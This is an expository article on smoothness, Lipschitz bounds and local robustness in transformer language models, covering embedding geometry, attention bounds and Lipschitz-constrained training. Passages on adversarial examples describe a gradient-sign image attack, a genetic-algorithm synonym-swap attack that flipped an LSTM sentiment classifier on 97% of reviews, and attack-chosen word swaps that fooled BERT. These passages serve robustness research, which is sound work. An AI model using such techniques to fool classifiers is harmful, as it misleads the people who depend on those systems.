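# Smoothness and local robustness in language models that read discrete tokens

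## What do smoothness and local robustness mean, and why is text different from images?

Smoothness and local robustness describe how a function behaves when its input changes a little. The output of a smooth function changes gradually, without jumps or kinks. A classifier, which assigns labels to inputs, is locally robust at an input if every input within a stated distance gets the same label. Both properties matter for neural networks because a trained network may fail on an input that is only very slightly different from one it handles well, and because many methods for explaining a network's answer rely on the slope of its output.

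Researchers developed most of the tools for measuring and improving these properties on image classifiers, whose inputs are grids of pixel brightnesses that can change by small amounts. A language model reads tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary that are often words or parts of words. An edit can swap, insert or delete a token, but it can't change one slightly. Inside the model, though, each token becomes a vector of real numbers, which can change by small amounts.

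### Slopes, distances and labels

The gradient of a function f at a point x is the vector of its partial derivatives, ∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …). It gives the rate at which the output changes with each input coordinate. With one variable, the gradient is the ordinary slope. For example, x² has slope 2x, so increasing x from 3 to 3.01 raises the output by about 0.06. This uses the approximation f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ, which holds only for small δ.

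In mathematics, a smooth function has derivatives of every order. The ReLU, max(0, x), is an activation function, one of the simple functions that networks apply between their layers. It isn't smooth, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth activation function with nearly the same graph, but it has a gradual curve where the ReLU has a corner.

The Lipschitz constant of a function f measures how steep f can get. It is the smallest number L for which ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v, where ‖·‖ is a norm, a measure of a vector's length. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that L equals the largest gradient norm when f is differentiable, has a single output, and is defined on a convex domain, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The sigmoid,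 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has a constant of 1/4 because that is its slope at its steepest point, x = 0 (Luo and colleagues correct an earlier figure of 1). The function x² has no finite constant because its slope grows without limit.

That constant is global, meaning it covers all inputs. A local constant covers only an ε-ball, the set B(x, ε) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} of points within ε of x. In one variable, the ball is the interval from x − ε to x + ε. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) describes the local constant as essentially the maximum slope within that neighbourhood. The local constant never exceeds the global one. For x² within 0.1 of x = 1, it is 2.2.

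Steepness and smoothness are separate properties. ReLU and softplus both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but only softplus is smooth. For explanations, it is often more useful to know how fast the gradient changes, and *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) defines its smoothness conditions in those terms. The slope of softplus is the sigmoid, which changes at a rate of at most 1/4. A sharper version, log(1 + e^(βx))/β, also has derivatives of every order, but its slope changes at a rate of up to β/4, which is 25 when β = 100. A mathematically smooth function can therefore behave in practice as if it had a kink.

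Local robustness concerns the label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier f ε-robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d may be any distance. A classifier that labels x "positive" whenever x > 0 is robust at x = 0.3 for every ε below 0.3. Its label jumps at the boundary, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The constant applies to the continuous score that determines the label. Suppose that score is the sigmoid of x, with "positive" above 0.5. At x = 2 the score is about 0.88. It can fall by at most 1/4 per unit, so no change smaller than about 1.52 can flip the label. The true boundary is 2 units away, so the guarantee is correct but somewhat conservative. Robustness is not evidence of accuracy, because a model that is robust but wrong at x is wrong throughout the ε-ball around x.

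### A sentence inside a transformer

Before a transformer, the network design behind current language models, processes the sentence "The film was good.", a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, here four words and a full stop, and replaces each with its index in the vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) explains that vocabularies consist mostly of word pieces because single letters make very long sequences, and whole words need a huge vocabulary that still fails on new words. The pieces do not always follow meaning. For example, a tokenizer may break "spending" into "sp" and "ending" (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*). Even with word pieces, vocabularies are large. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, according to *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*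 (2026).

The model then looks up each index in an embedding matrix, which has one vector for each vocabulary entry. The vector it finds is the token's embedding. Many designs add a second vector that encodes the token's position, because "good" would otherwise have the same vector in first place as in fourth.

The five vectors pass through a stack of layers, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe as a series of additions to a running vector at each position. Three operations do the work:

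- Normalization rescales a vector before each block. The standard form subtracts the mean of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation; some recent models skip the subtraction.
- Attention moves information between positions. Position i receives a weighted sum of transformed vectors from itself and earlier positions j, with weights softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where q and k are linear transformations of the vectors at the two positions, d is their length, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. This is how the vector at the full stop can take in the word "good".
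- The feed-forward block works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies an activation function, and multiplies by another matrix.

At the end, the model multiplies the last position's vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. To use the model as a sentiment classifier, one can ask it for the sentiment of a text and compare the logits of "positive" and "negative".

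Everything after the lookup is smooth under mild conditions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the final vector is a real-analytic function of the input embeddings, a stronger property than having derivatives of every order. Their proof requires an analytic activation function, such as GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and a small positive constant inside the normalization to prevent division by zero. These conditions make each step analytic, so the finite sequence of steps is analytic too. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) extends the list of suitable activations to SiLU, another smooth function common in recent models.

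Language models have an advantage in smoothness over many image classifiers. ReLU networks have sharp transitions, and *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) attributes the grainy look of their gradients to these transitions. The advantage is limited, because an analytic function can still be arbitrarily steep, and standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

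*Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that the gradient can reach only as far back as the embeddings. It cannot pass through the lookup to the token's index, because the index is an arbitrary label. The index after that of "good" may belong to an unrelated token, and the table has no entry halfway between the two, so the output has no derivative with respect to the index. One can rewrite the lookup as the product of the embedding matrix and a vector with a 1 at the token's index and 0 elsewhere, and that product has a derivative with respect to the vector. But a small step from the vector for "good" gives a mixture such as nine tenths "good" and one tenth "bad", which doesn't correspond to any text.

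### Pixels and words

Digital images are also discrete. They often store 8 bits per pixel, which allows 256 levels spaced 1/255 of the range apart. Images are convenient because these levels are ordered and a viewer does not notice a single step. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when no pixel moves by more than the precision of the encoding, but showed that classifiers do. They computed the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the pixels and shifted each pixel by ε according to the sign of its gradient, turning the image x into x + ε · sign(∇J). With ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit after the network converts the image to real numbers, the shift changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

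Their explanation is that many small changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n coordinates and the weights have average size m, the shift moves the score by εmn, which grows with n while each change stays invisible. The same arithmetic applies to embeddings. Five tokens with 4,096 coordinates each have 20,480 coordinates in total, so tiny changes to all of them can have a large combined effect.

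Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. "Good" can become "fine" or "bad", but no word is one per cent of the way to either. A small edit can also change the meaning. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that deleting a single negation changes a sentence's sentiment, whereas altering individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. With Gemma 3's vocabulary, about 1.3 million sentences are one substitution away from "The film was good.", and one of them is "The film was bad." A sentiment classifier that labels both sentences correctly is therefore not robust at a distance of one edit, and it should not be. With images, one would choose a smaller ε to avoid this problem, but there is no edit distance between zero and one.

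Researchers therefore tend to restrict the ball to replacements that keep the meaning. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) searched for such replacements with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient. It drew candidates from near-synonyms and used a language model to discard those that did not fit the context. The target was an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The search reversed its prediction on 97% of the reviews attacked, changing 14.7% of the words on average. For one review, the prediction went from negative to positive after swaps such as "horrific" for "terrible" and "youngsters" for "kids". When 20 volunteers labelled the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. The classifier clearly should have been robust to these changes, but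 defining this kind of robustness requires a judgement about which words mean the same, which a norm on pixels does not.

A perturbation of a language model's input can be made in either of two spaces. *PerturbScore* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) defines both kinds of perturbation. In embedding space, the continuous space of vectors that the model computes on, a perturbation adds a matrix δ to the embeddings, and its size is the norm ‖δ‖. In token space, the discrete set of all token sequences, a perturbation turns one text into another, and the simplest measure of its size is the number of edits. The definition of ε-robustness applies in both spaces because it requires only a distance.

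The two distances are not interchangeable, and neither alone predicts the effect on the model. Li and colleagues show two altered versions of a news item about a battery recall, each with five words replaced. The text classifier BERT had classified the original as science and technology with a probability of 100%. It classified the version with replacements chosen by an attack algorithm as business (81%), but still classified the version with random replacements as science and technology (90%). In embedding space, the input can change without changing the text. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that when perturbed embeddings were mapped back to the most similar token in the vocabulary, the tokens could stay the same even though the vectors had changed substantially. A ball in embedding space can therefore contain infinitely many model inputs that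 all correspond to the same sentence.

### Gradients as explanations

An attribution gives each token a score meant to measure how much the token contributed to an output, such as the logit f of "positive". Gradient methods compute this score from the gradient of f with respect to the token's embedding xᵢ alone. The gradient norm ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖ is the length of that gradient, and gradient times input is the dot product ∇f(xᵢ) · xᵢ.

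Suppose "good" has the embedding (2, −1), with two coordinates instead of thousands, and the gradient of the logit there is (0.3, 0.4). The gradient norm is 0.5, so the logit rises by about 0.5 per unit if the embedding moves in the direction that raises it fastest. The norm is never negative, so it cannot separate tokens that favour "positive" from tokens that count against it. Gradient times input is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and this score can be positive or negative. It is a linear estimate of how much the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to the zero vector, which normally isn't the embedding of any token. Gradient times input is zero when the gradient and embedding are perpendicular, however steep the function is.

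Papers use these names for slightly different scores. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) adds up the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates, which gives 0.7 here. Zhang and colleagues square the products in gradient times input before adding them, which gives 0.52 and discards the sign. A contrastive variant uses the difference between two logits, such as those of "has" and "have", to explain why the model preferred one word to the other.

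Raw gradients can also understate how much an input matters. At x = 10, the sigmoid's slope is below 0.0001, so a gradient score would make x look irrelevant, even though the output would drop from almost 1 to 0.5 if x fell to zero. Ferrando and colleagues list this problem, called saturation, and noise among the reasons researchers turned to more elaborate methods.

The remedies developed for image models all use small continuous changes to the input. Instead of using a single gradient, SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients averages them along a line from a reference input to the actual one. Adversarial training fits the model to the most damaging nearby inputs that an attack can find. Certification computes a distance within which no change can alter the label, though some methods have a small stated probability of error. In a language model,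 these small changes exist only in embedding space, whereas typos, rephrasings and attacks on a prompt change its tokens. We therefore need to ask which of these remedies are still meaningful for text.

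## What lies between two tokens in embedding space?

The effect of a small step in embedding space depends on the step's size relative to the distances between tokens and on how the model processes the points between them.

### How far apart tokens are

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the distance from each token embedding to the nearest other embedding in BERT-tiny, a small version of BERT with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. They used the maximum norm, which is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Their certificates for attention heads allow every coordinate of the input embeddings to move by up to ε, with ε between 0.001 and 0.002. Dividing ε by a token's measured distance gives the fraction of the distance to the nearest other embedding that the certificate covers.

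| Token | Distance to nearest token | Share covered by ε = 0.001 | Share covered by ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pair | 0.030 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 10th percentile | 0.072 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Median | 0.106 | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 90th percentile | 0.134 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The larger radius is only a fifteenth of the distance between the two closest tokens in the vocabulary. No two tokens' balls would touch until the radius reached 0.015.

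*LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the angles between token embeddings in eight larger and more recent models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. It sampled 4,096 tokens from each model and compared each token with the rest of the vocabulary, using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Depending on the model, between 94.8% and 99.9% of pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, so almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular. The average cosine between a token and its closest neighbour ranged from 0.23 in Qwen3-8B to 0.49 in Moonlight-16B.

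Two vectors of length r with cosine c are r√(2(1 − c)) apart. The nearest token is about 1.24r away at a cosine of 0.23 and 1.01r away at 0.49. An arbitrary token is about 1.40r away, so the nearest is only 12% to 28% closer. If the lengths differ, the distance is still at least r√(1 − c²), or 0.87r at a cosine of 0.49. A step of 1% of the embedding's length therefore covers at most about 1.2% of the distance to another token.

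Some tokens are closer together than these averages. One in a hundred of the sampled Moonlight tokens has a neighbour with a cosine of about 0.81 or more, which could be as close as 0.59r. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) reports that the distances between tokens cluster around a typical value in Pythia and OPT, but spread down to zero in Llama and OLMo. When the distance between two tokens is near zero, even a tiny ball around one contains the other.

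The gaps between tokens are wide, but the choice of neighbours is not arbitrary, because different language models learn much the same arrangement around most tokens. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) approximates each embedding as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours and finds that, for most tokens, the weights are very similar across models.

### Noise in thousands of dimensions

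Several remedies developed for images add Gaussian noise. Each of the d coordinates gets an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The squared length of the noise is the sum of d squares that average σ² each, so the length is about σ√d. With 4,096 coordinates, that is 64σ, and the actual length rarely differs from it by more than 2σ.

In an embedding of length 1 with 4,096 coordinates, the typical coordinate size is 1/64, or about 0.016. Adding noise of that size (σ = 0.016) to each coordinate moves the embedding by about 1.02. This is about as far as swapping the token for its nearest neighbor would move it, which is 1.01 at the Moonlight average.

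The noisy embedding is still nearest to its original token, however. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the line towards any particular neighbour, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance to that neighbour grows from 1.01 to about 1.44, while the original token is only 1.02 away. For the neighbour to become nearer, the noise's component towards it would have to exceed half the original distance of 1.01, which is about 31 standard deviations of that component.

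Jia and colleagues measured how much noise it takes to hide a token's identity. They drew 128 noise vectors for each of 4,096 tokens of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B and ranked all 130,068 tokens by their angle to the noisy vector. The noise had to be about 14.2 times as long as the embedding before the original token lost first place in half of the cases.

A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Suppose all tokens are perpendicular and the noise is κ times as long as the embedding. The noise's component along any one token's direction has a standard deviation of κ/64. The largest of 130,067 such components is typically 4.44 standard deviations, which equals the original token's head start of 1 when 4.44κ/64 = 1, or κ ≈ 14.4.

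They ranked tokens by angle because plain distance also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If an embedding of length 1 shrinks to 0.37 without changing direction, a perpendicular token of length 0.5 becomes the nearest one by distance. Which token is nearest can therefore depend on the measure. Even when the nearest token is the correct one, the model may not read the noisy vector as that token, since ordinary training on text never includes such vectors.

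### Between apples and bananas

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) examined how six open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, respond to points between token embeddings. They replaced the embedding of one word in a prompt with the mixture (1 − λ) · e(apples) + λ · e(bananas), where e(·) is a word's embedding, and increased λ from 0 to 1.

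Such mixtures are unusual even in length. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only about 0.71. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked positions. Halfway mixtures of the mask token's embedding and a blend of four candidate tokens' embeddings were shorter than either of the two vectors being mixed at 99.4% of positions.

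The models' answers were nevertheless orderly. Let ★ stand for the mixture. As the mixture shifted from apples to bananas, Llama 3's answer to "Are ★ red?" moved gradually from "yes" to "no", while it answered "yes" throughout when asked whether ★ are a fruit. It continued "Alice bought some ★ at the" as if ★ were an ordinary noun. For "The most common colour for ★ is", it answered "red" and "yellow" at the ends and "green" in the middle. Gemma 1 and Mistral also answered "green", and Gemma 2 partly did. When the prompt asked the models to repeat the word, only tokens related to apples and bananas received high probabilities, so the mixture was not simply the embedding of a third fruit.

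Some of this follows from how the network is built. Its output is a continuous function of the embeddings, so if "yes" is the most likely token at one end of the path and "no" at the other, the two must be equally likely somewhere in between. But continuity doesn't rule out unrelated tokens becoming the most likely in the middle, or the whole change happening within a thousandth of the path, so it took an experiment to show that the models' predictions stay on topic.

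Marro and colleagues then tested 50 pairs of objects with four yes-or-no questions per pair, moving from one object to the other in 40 steps. They left out cases in which the two names had different numbers of tokens. They measured abruptness by dividing the steepest slope of the answer's probability by the total range of that probability, so a perfectly even change would score 1. The average was 6.2, with model averages from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi 3, so the change is continuous but can be concentrated in about a sixth of the path. In 21% of the cases (10% for Gemma 2 and 32% for Llama 3), the probability of "yes" or "no" also went at least 0.05 outside the range between its endpoint values, so the answers for two tokens are not enough to predict the answers between them.

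A plain average of the model's answers for apples and bananas could explain the green fruit. Suppose the model gives apples a 50% chance of being red and a 40% chance of being green, and bananas a 50% chance of being yellow and a 40% chance of being green. The average puts green first at 40%, with red and yellow at 25% each. The experiment also used pairs of objects that have properties in common, so it doesn't show how a model treats a mixture of "apples" and "although", or a random step away from "apples".

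### Half a word

In another experiment in the same paper, Marro and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed and varied how long each token lasts. Ordinary attention counts every token once. They multiplied the attention weight of token k by a duration dₖ, making it proportional to dₖ · exp(q · kₖ / √d), and moved the positions closer together to match. If all durations are 1, this is the standard transformer, so the method works on trained models without changing their parameters.

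They gave Llama 3 a sentence that contained "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they reduced the duration of the four tokens, the model's top answer went from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. They repeated this with 200 counting tasks, reducing the durations to as little as a tenth, and counted how many different numbers became the top answer in each task. The models averaged 2.9 different answers per task, from 1.85 for Mistral to 3.6 for Llama 2, while a model that ignored duration would give only one. They then divided each count by the number of repeated words to get a score. The average score was 0.74, compared with 0.26 for a model that ignored duration. Some of the answers were outside the expected range of 1 to the number of repeated words. Excluding them lowers Gemma 1's score from 0.51 to 0.35.

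Marro and colleagues consider the results incompatible with the view that language models treat text as discrete, but the attention formula accounts for part of them. Four identical tokens with duration ½ contribute 4 · ½ · exp(q · k / √d) · v to the sum, where v is the vector that attention passes on. Two tokens with duration 1 contribute the same amount, and both groups span the same stretch of positions. The method itself therefore makes half-length tokens add up to whole ones, and the finding is that the models turn the total into a sensible count.

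A test with sums fits this reading. When the second number in "The sum of 24 and 13 is" shrank, Llama 2 began to answer as if 13 were a single digit, and the first digit of its answer changed from 3 to 2. Across the models, answers of this kind became the most likely in 87% of the usable cases. The figure was only 26% for Llama 3, which reads a two-digit number as one token and so has no separate digits to merge.

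### Do tokens lie on a smooth surface?

If token embeddings lay on a smooth surface, a short path along it could lead from each token to related ones. Such a surface, in any number of dimensions, is called a manifold. Up close, it looks like flat space of one fixed dimension, as the Earth's surface looks like a plane. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether tokens are arranged this way.

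The test counts the tokens within a distance r of a given token. On a gently curved manifold of dimension n, the count grows like rⁿ, so doubling r multiplies it by 4 in two dimensions and by 8 in three. Plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r therefore gives a straight line with slope n. A statistically significant change in slope is evidence that the tokens don't lie on such a manifold.

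A looser hypothesis, the fibre bundle, allows the slope to fall as r grows. This happens on a long, narrow strip of paper, where a small circle encloses a two-dimensional patch and a large one encloses a section that is nearly one-dimensional. If the slope rises instead, the test rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis as well.

Robinson and colleagues rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 54 of Pythia's 50,254. Mistral 7B and Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics, have 32,016 tokens each, and they rejected the hypothesis at 40 of Mistral's and 33 of Llemma's. They also rejected the fibre bundle hypothesis at 19 tokens in GPT-2, three in Mistral and one in Llemma.

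These counts are less certain than the finding that at least one token is irregular, which is enough to rule out a manifold. The threshold was a p-value of 0.001, which without a correction for multiple testing would produce about 50 false alarms in a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's and 32 in one the size of Mistral's. The paper states that its p-values account for multiple testing. Even if they did not, the strongest rejection in each model would remain significant, because its p-value multiplied by the vocabulary size is about 1% or less.

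The estimated dimensions are also evidence against a connected manifold, which would have the same dimension everywhere. At small radii, a quarter of Mistral's tokens have an estimated local dimension of 9 or less, and a quarter have 220 or more. The test cannot rule out a sharply curved manifold, because it assumes a limit on curvature that Robinson and colleagues set by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

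So no single radius defines "nearby" for the whole vocabulary. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) found a few tokens in Llemma with hardly any neighbours. Around the token for a closing brace, the number of tokens within a given distance rises almost vertically at about 1.2, so a ball slightly smaller than that misses many tokens that a slightly larger one includes. Nearly perpendicular vectors of similar length would produce such a jump, because they are all about equally far apart.

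They also prompted Llemma with each token in turn and estimated dimensions from the probabilities in its responses. These estimates matched the embeddings' dimensions much better at large radii than at small radii, which suggests that the coarse arrangement of tokens affects the output more than their fine arrangement does.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable responses, but leave the experiments to future work. The geometry alone does not imply this instability, because the network accepts any vector as input and is just as smooth around an isolated token as around one with many close neighbors.

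### What a ball around an embedding contains

With the radii used for BERT-tiny, a ball around a token's embedding contains no other token's embedding, but it does contain infinitely many vectors that no text can produce. A certificate for this ball therefore does not cover synonyms or typos. Zhang and colleagues state this limit explicitly and say that their radii represent both attacks that alter the vectors directly and prompt tuning, which trains input vectors that need not belong to any token.

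A larger ball is an imperfect solution. For the median token, the radius must grow 53-fold, from 0.002 to 0.106, to reach the nearest neighbour. The ball then includes that one replacement, at its edge, along with every mixture of the two embeddings and every other combination of coordinate changes up to that size. A certificate would have to hold for all of them, and a single vector that never occurs in text could make it fail.

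A ball of any radius excludes insertions and deletions, because they change the number of vectors and every point in the ball has the same number as the original sentence.

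## How fast can a transformer's output change when its embeddings move?

A small Lipschitz constant L would guarantee that a transformer produces similar logits for nearby embeddings. But standard attention has no finite L unless its inputs are limited in size, and the bounds researchers can prove for accurate models are far too large to be useful.

### Attention has no global constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz. An example with three positions of one coordinate each shows why. Let the inputs be t, s and −s, set all the layer's weight matrices to 1, and let the first position attend to all three. Its output is the average of t, s and −s, weighted in proportion to e^(t²), e^(ts) and e^(−ts).

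At t = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 0. A small increase in t shifts weight from −s to s, which raises the output. The derivative of the output with respect to t at t = 0 is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 100, moving t from 0 to 0.01 raises the output from 0 to about 57.5. Since s can be any number, no constant bounds the derivative for all inputs.

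The term 2s²/3 is the variance of the three inputs. Kim and colleagues show more generally that when one input is zero, the derivative grows with the variance of the others. They warn that training may become unstable when some inputs are close to zero and others are large.

Kim and colleagues' alternative, L2 attention, replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance, making the weights proportional to exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √d). In the example, the weights become 1, e^(−(t−s)²) and e^(−(t+s)²), so distant inputs get little weight. The derivative at t = 0 is now 1.42 for s = 1 and 1.00 for s = 10, and it never exceeds 1.65. Kim and colleagues proved that the full layer is Lipschitz if the same matrix produces the queries q and the keys k, but it may not be if the matrices differ. Their bound still grows with the number of tokens n, roughly as √n · log n. Brau and colleagues describe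 LipsFormer, a later design for image models that replaces every component of the transformer with a Lipschitz one, such as a scaled cosine in place of the dot product.

Most language models keep the dot product and have normalization layers, which limit the size of the inputs to attention. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) point out that normalization places every vector on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on the layer's learned parameters. In the example, this would cap s, and if the cap were 10, the derivative at t = 0 could not exceed 67. More generally, a function with continuous derivatives has a finite Lipschitz constant on any closed, bounded and convex region.

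Normalization can itself be steep, though, because it divides by a standard deviation that may be close to zero. Its slope would grow without limit if not for the small constant ε in the denominator, which keeps it to at most 1/√ε before any learned rescaling, or 1,000 when ε = 10⁻⁶. Standard transformers can therefore have a finite bound on how fast their output changes, but each normalization layer may multiply that bound by 1,000.

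### What happens with longer inputs

Castin and colleagues bounded the constant of an attention layer whose input vectors have length at most R:

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

Here n is the number of tokens, V is the matrix that produces the vectors attention passes on, and A combines the query and key matrices. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For fixed weights and R, the bound grows as √n.

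Suppose all n positions attend only to the first token, and the value matrix V leaves lengths unchanged. If only that token's vector moves, by a distance δ, each of the n outputs also moves by δ, so the combined change has length √(nδ²) = √n · δ. But when all n vectors are identical and V is the identity, the local Lipschitz constant is 1 for every n.

The √n growth must eventually stop, because a second bound that doesn't depend on n becomes the smaller one. Castin and colleagues show that the worst case grows as √n until n reaches about e^(2R²γ), where γ depends on A. They estimate R²γ at 100 to 1,000 in BERT and GPT-2, which puts the limit at e²⁰⁰ tokens or more.

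One study computed the local Lipschitz constant of single attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. In pretrained BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew as about n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens. The constant grew as √n when the study replaced the text with vectors designed to make the constant large, using one vector and n − 1 identical ones chosen to compete with it.

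If an input becomes 64 times as long, the constant grows by a factor of 8 under √n growth and about 2.8 under n^(1/4) growth. The 2.8 figure is an extrapolation when applied to an increase from 100 tokens to 6,400, and n^(1/4) growth does not hold for every trained model. In pretrained GPT-2, the constant sometimes grew faster than √n because the vectors entering attention changed in size with the length of the passage. Castin and colleagues attribute this change in size to GPT-2's learned position vectors. The theorem still holds for GPT-2, but R is no longer fixed.

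The growth also depends on how we measure distance. The √n appears because the Euclidean norm adds up changes across positions. If we instead measure distance by the largest change at any one position, the input and output in the example above both change by δ, so the ratio is 1 for every n.

### How layer bounds multiply

If one layer can stretch a change by a factor of 3 and the next by a factor of 5, the two together can stretch it by at most 15. The product of the layers' constants therefore bounds the whole network. A transformer adds each block's output to its input, and the bound for x + block(x) is 1 plus the block's constant. Even if every block had a constant of only 1, the bound would double with each addition, reaching 2²⁴, or about 17 million, after 24 additions.

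The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, one matrix might multiply the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next might multiply the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

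Individual components come close to their worst case. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2. The slope approaches this value when two options share nearly all the probability equally. Small changes to real attention scores produced ratios of output change to input change as high as 0.4995 in Qwen3 8B and 0.4999 in GPT-2. Most of the slack in bounds for the whole model must therefore come from how the component bounds are combined.

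Luo and colleagues cite an estimate of that slack for simple feedforward networks. If the directions of greatest stretch in successive layers were random and independent, the product would be too large by a factor of about π for each layer after the first. For 24 layers, that is π²³, or about 270 billion. Trained layers are not independent, so this figure only illustrates the slack and can't be used to correct the product. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks.

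### Training a transformer to obey a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, controlled the bound during training. They measured a vector by its RMS size, the square root of the average squared coordinate, and took the largest value over all token positions. They removed the normalization layers and changed the rest of the network:

- A weighted average, with 23/24 of the running vector and 1/24 of the block's output, replaces the usual addition. If the block has a constant of at most 1, so does the average, and depth alone no longer raises the bound.
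- Attention divides its dot products by d instead of √d, and its output by 3. If its queries, keys and values have an RMS size of at most 1, these changes keep its constant at or below 1.
- The activation function is GELU divided by 1.1289, its steepest slope.
- After every training step, the method shrinks any weight matrix that could stretch a vector by more than a chosen cap. It also keeps the RMS size of every embedding at or below 1.

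The models had 145 million parameters and were trained on web text. Accuracy was the share of next tokens they predicted correctly. The baseline was a heavily tuned version of GPT-2, and a version of LipsFormer was also trained for comparison.

| Model | Cap on weights | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
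| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 0.7 billion | 61 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |

With a cap of 1, no block can enlarge a change, and most of the bound of 10 comes from a fixed factor of 8 applied to the final logits. But accuracy falls to little more than half the baseline's. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to raise the cap to 16 and train on four times as many tokens.

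The exponent is as high as 264 largely because, without normalization, the calculation has to assume that every block enlarges the activations, the vectors inside the network, as much as its weights permit. Two matrices at the cap of 16 can make a feed-forward block's output 16 · 16 / 1.1289 ≈ 227 times as large as its input. After averaging, the running vector can grow by a factor of (23 + 227)/24 ≈ 10.4. Twelve such blocks allow growth by a factor of more than a trillion, without counting attention. The bound for attention grows with the square of the activations' size, so the bounds for the later attention layers contain the square of that growth.

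In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest coordinate of any activation was 160. Newhouse and colleagues take this as evidence that the model operates far from the worst case, and it does show that the assumed growth doesn't occur on ordinary text. But it doesn't determine the true Lipschitz constant, because a function whose values stay small can still change quickly. For example, sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 1,000.

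The constraints worked better on an easier task. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted 60% of the characters in Shakespeare's text correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned.

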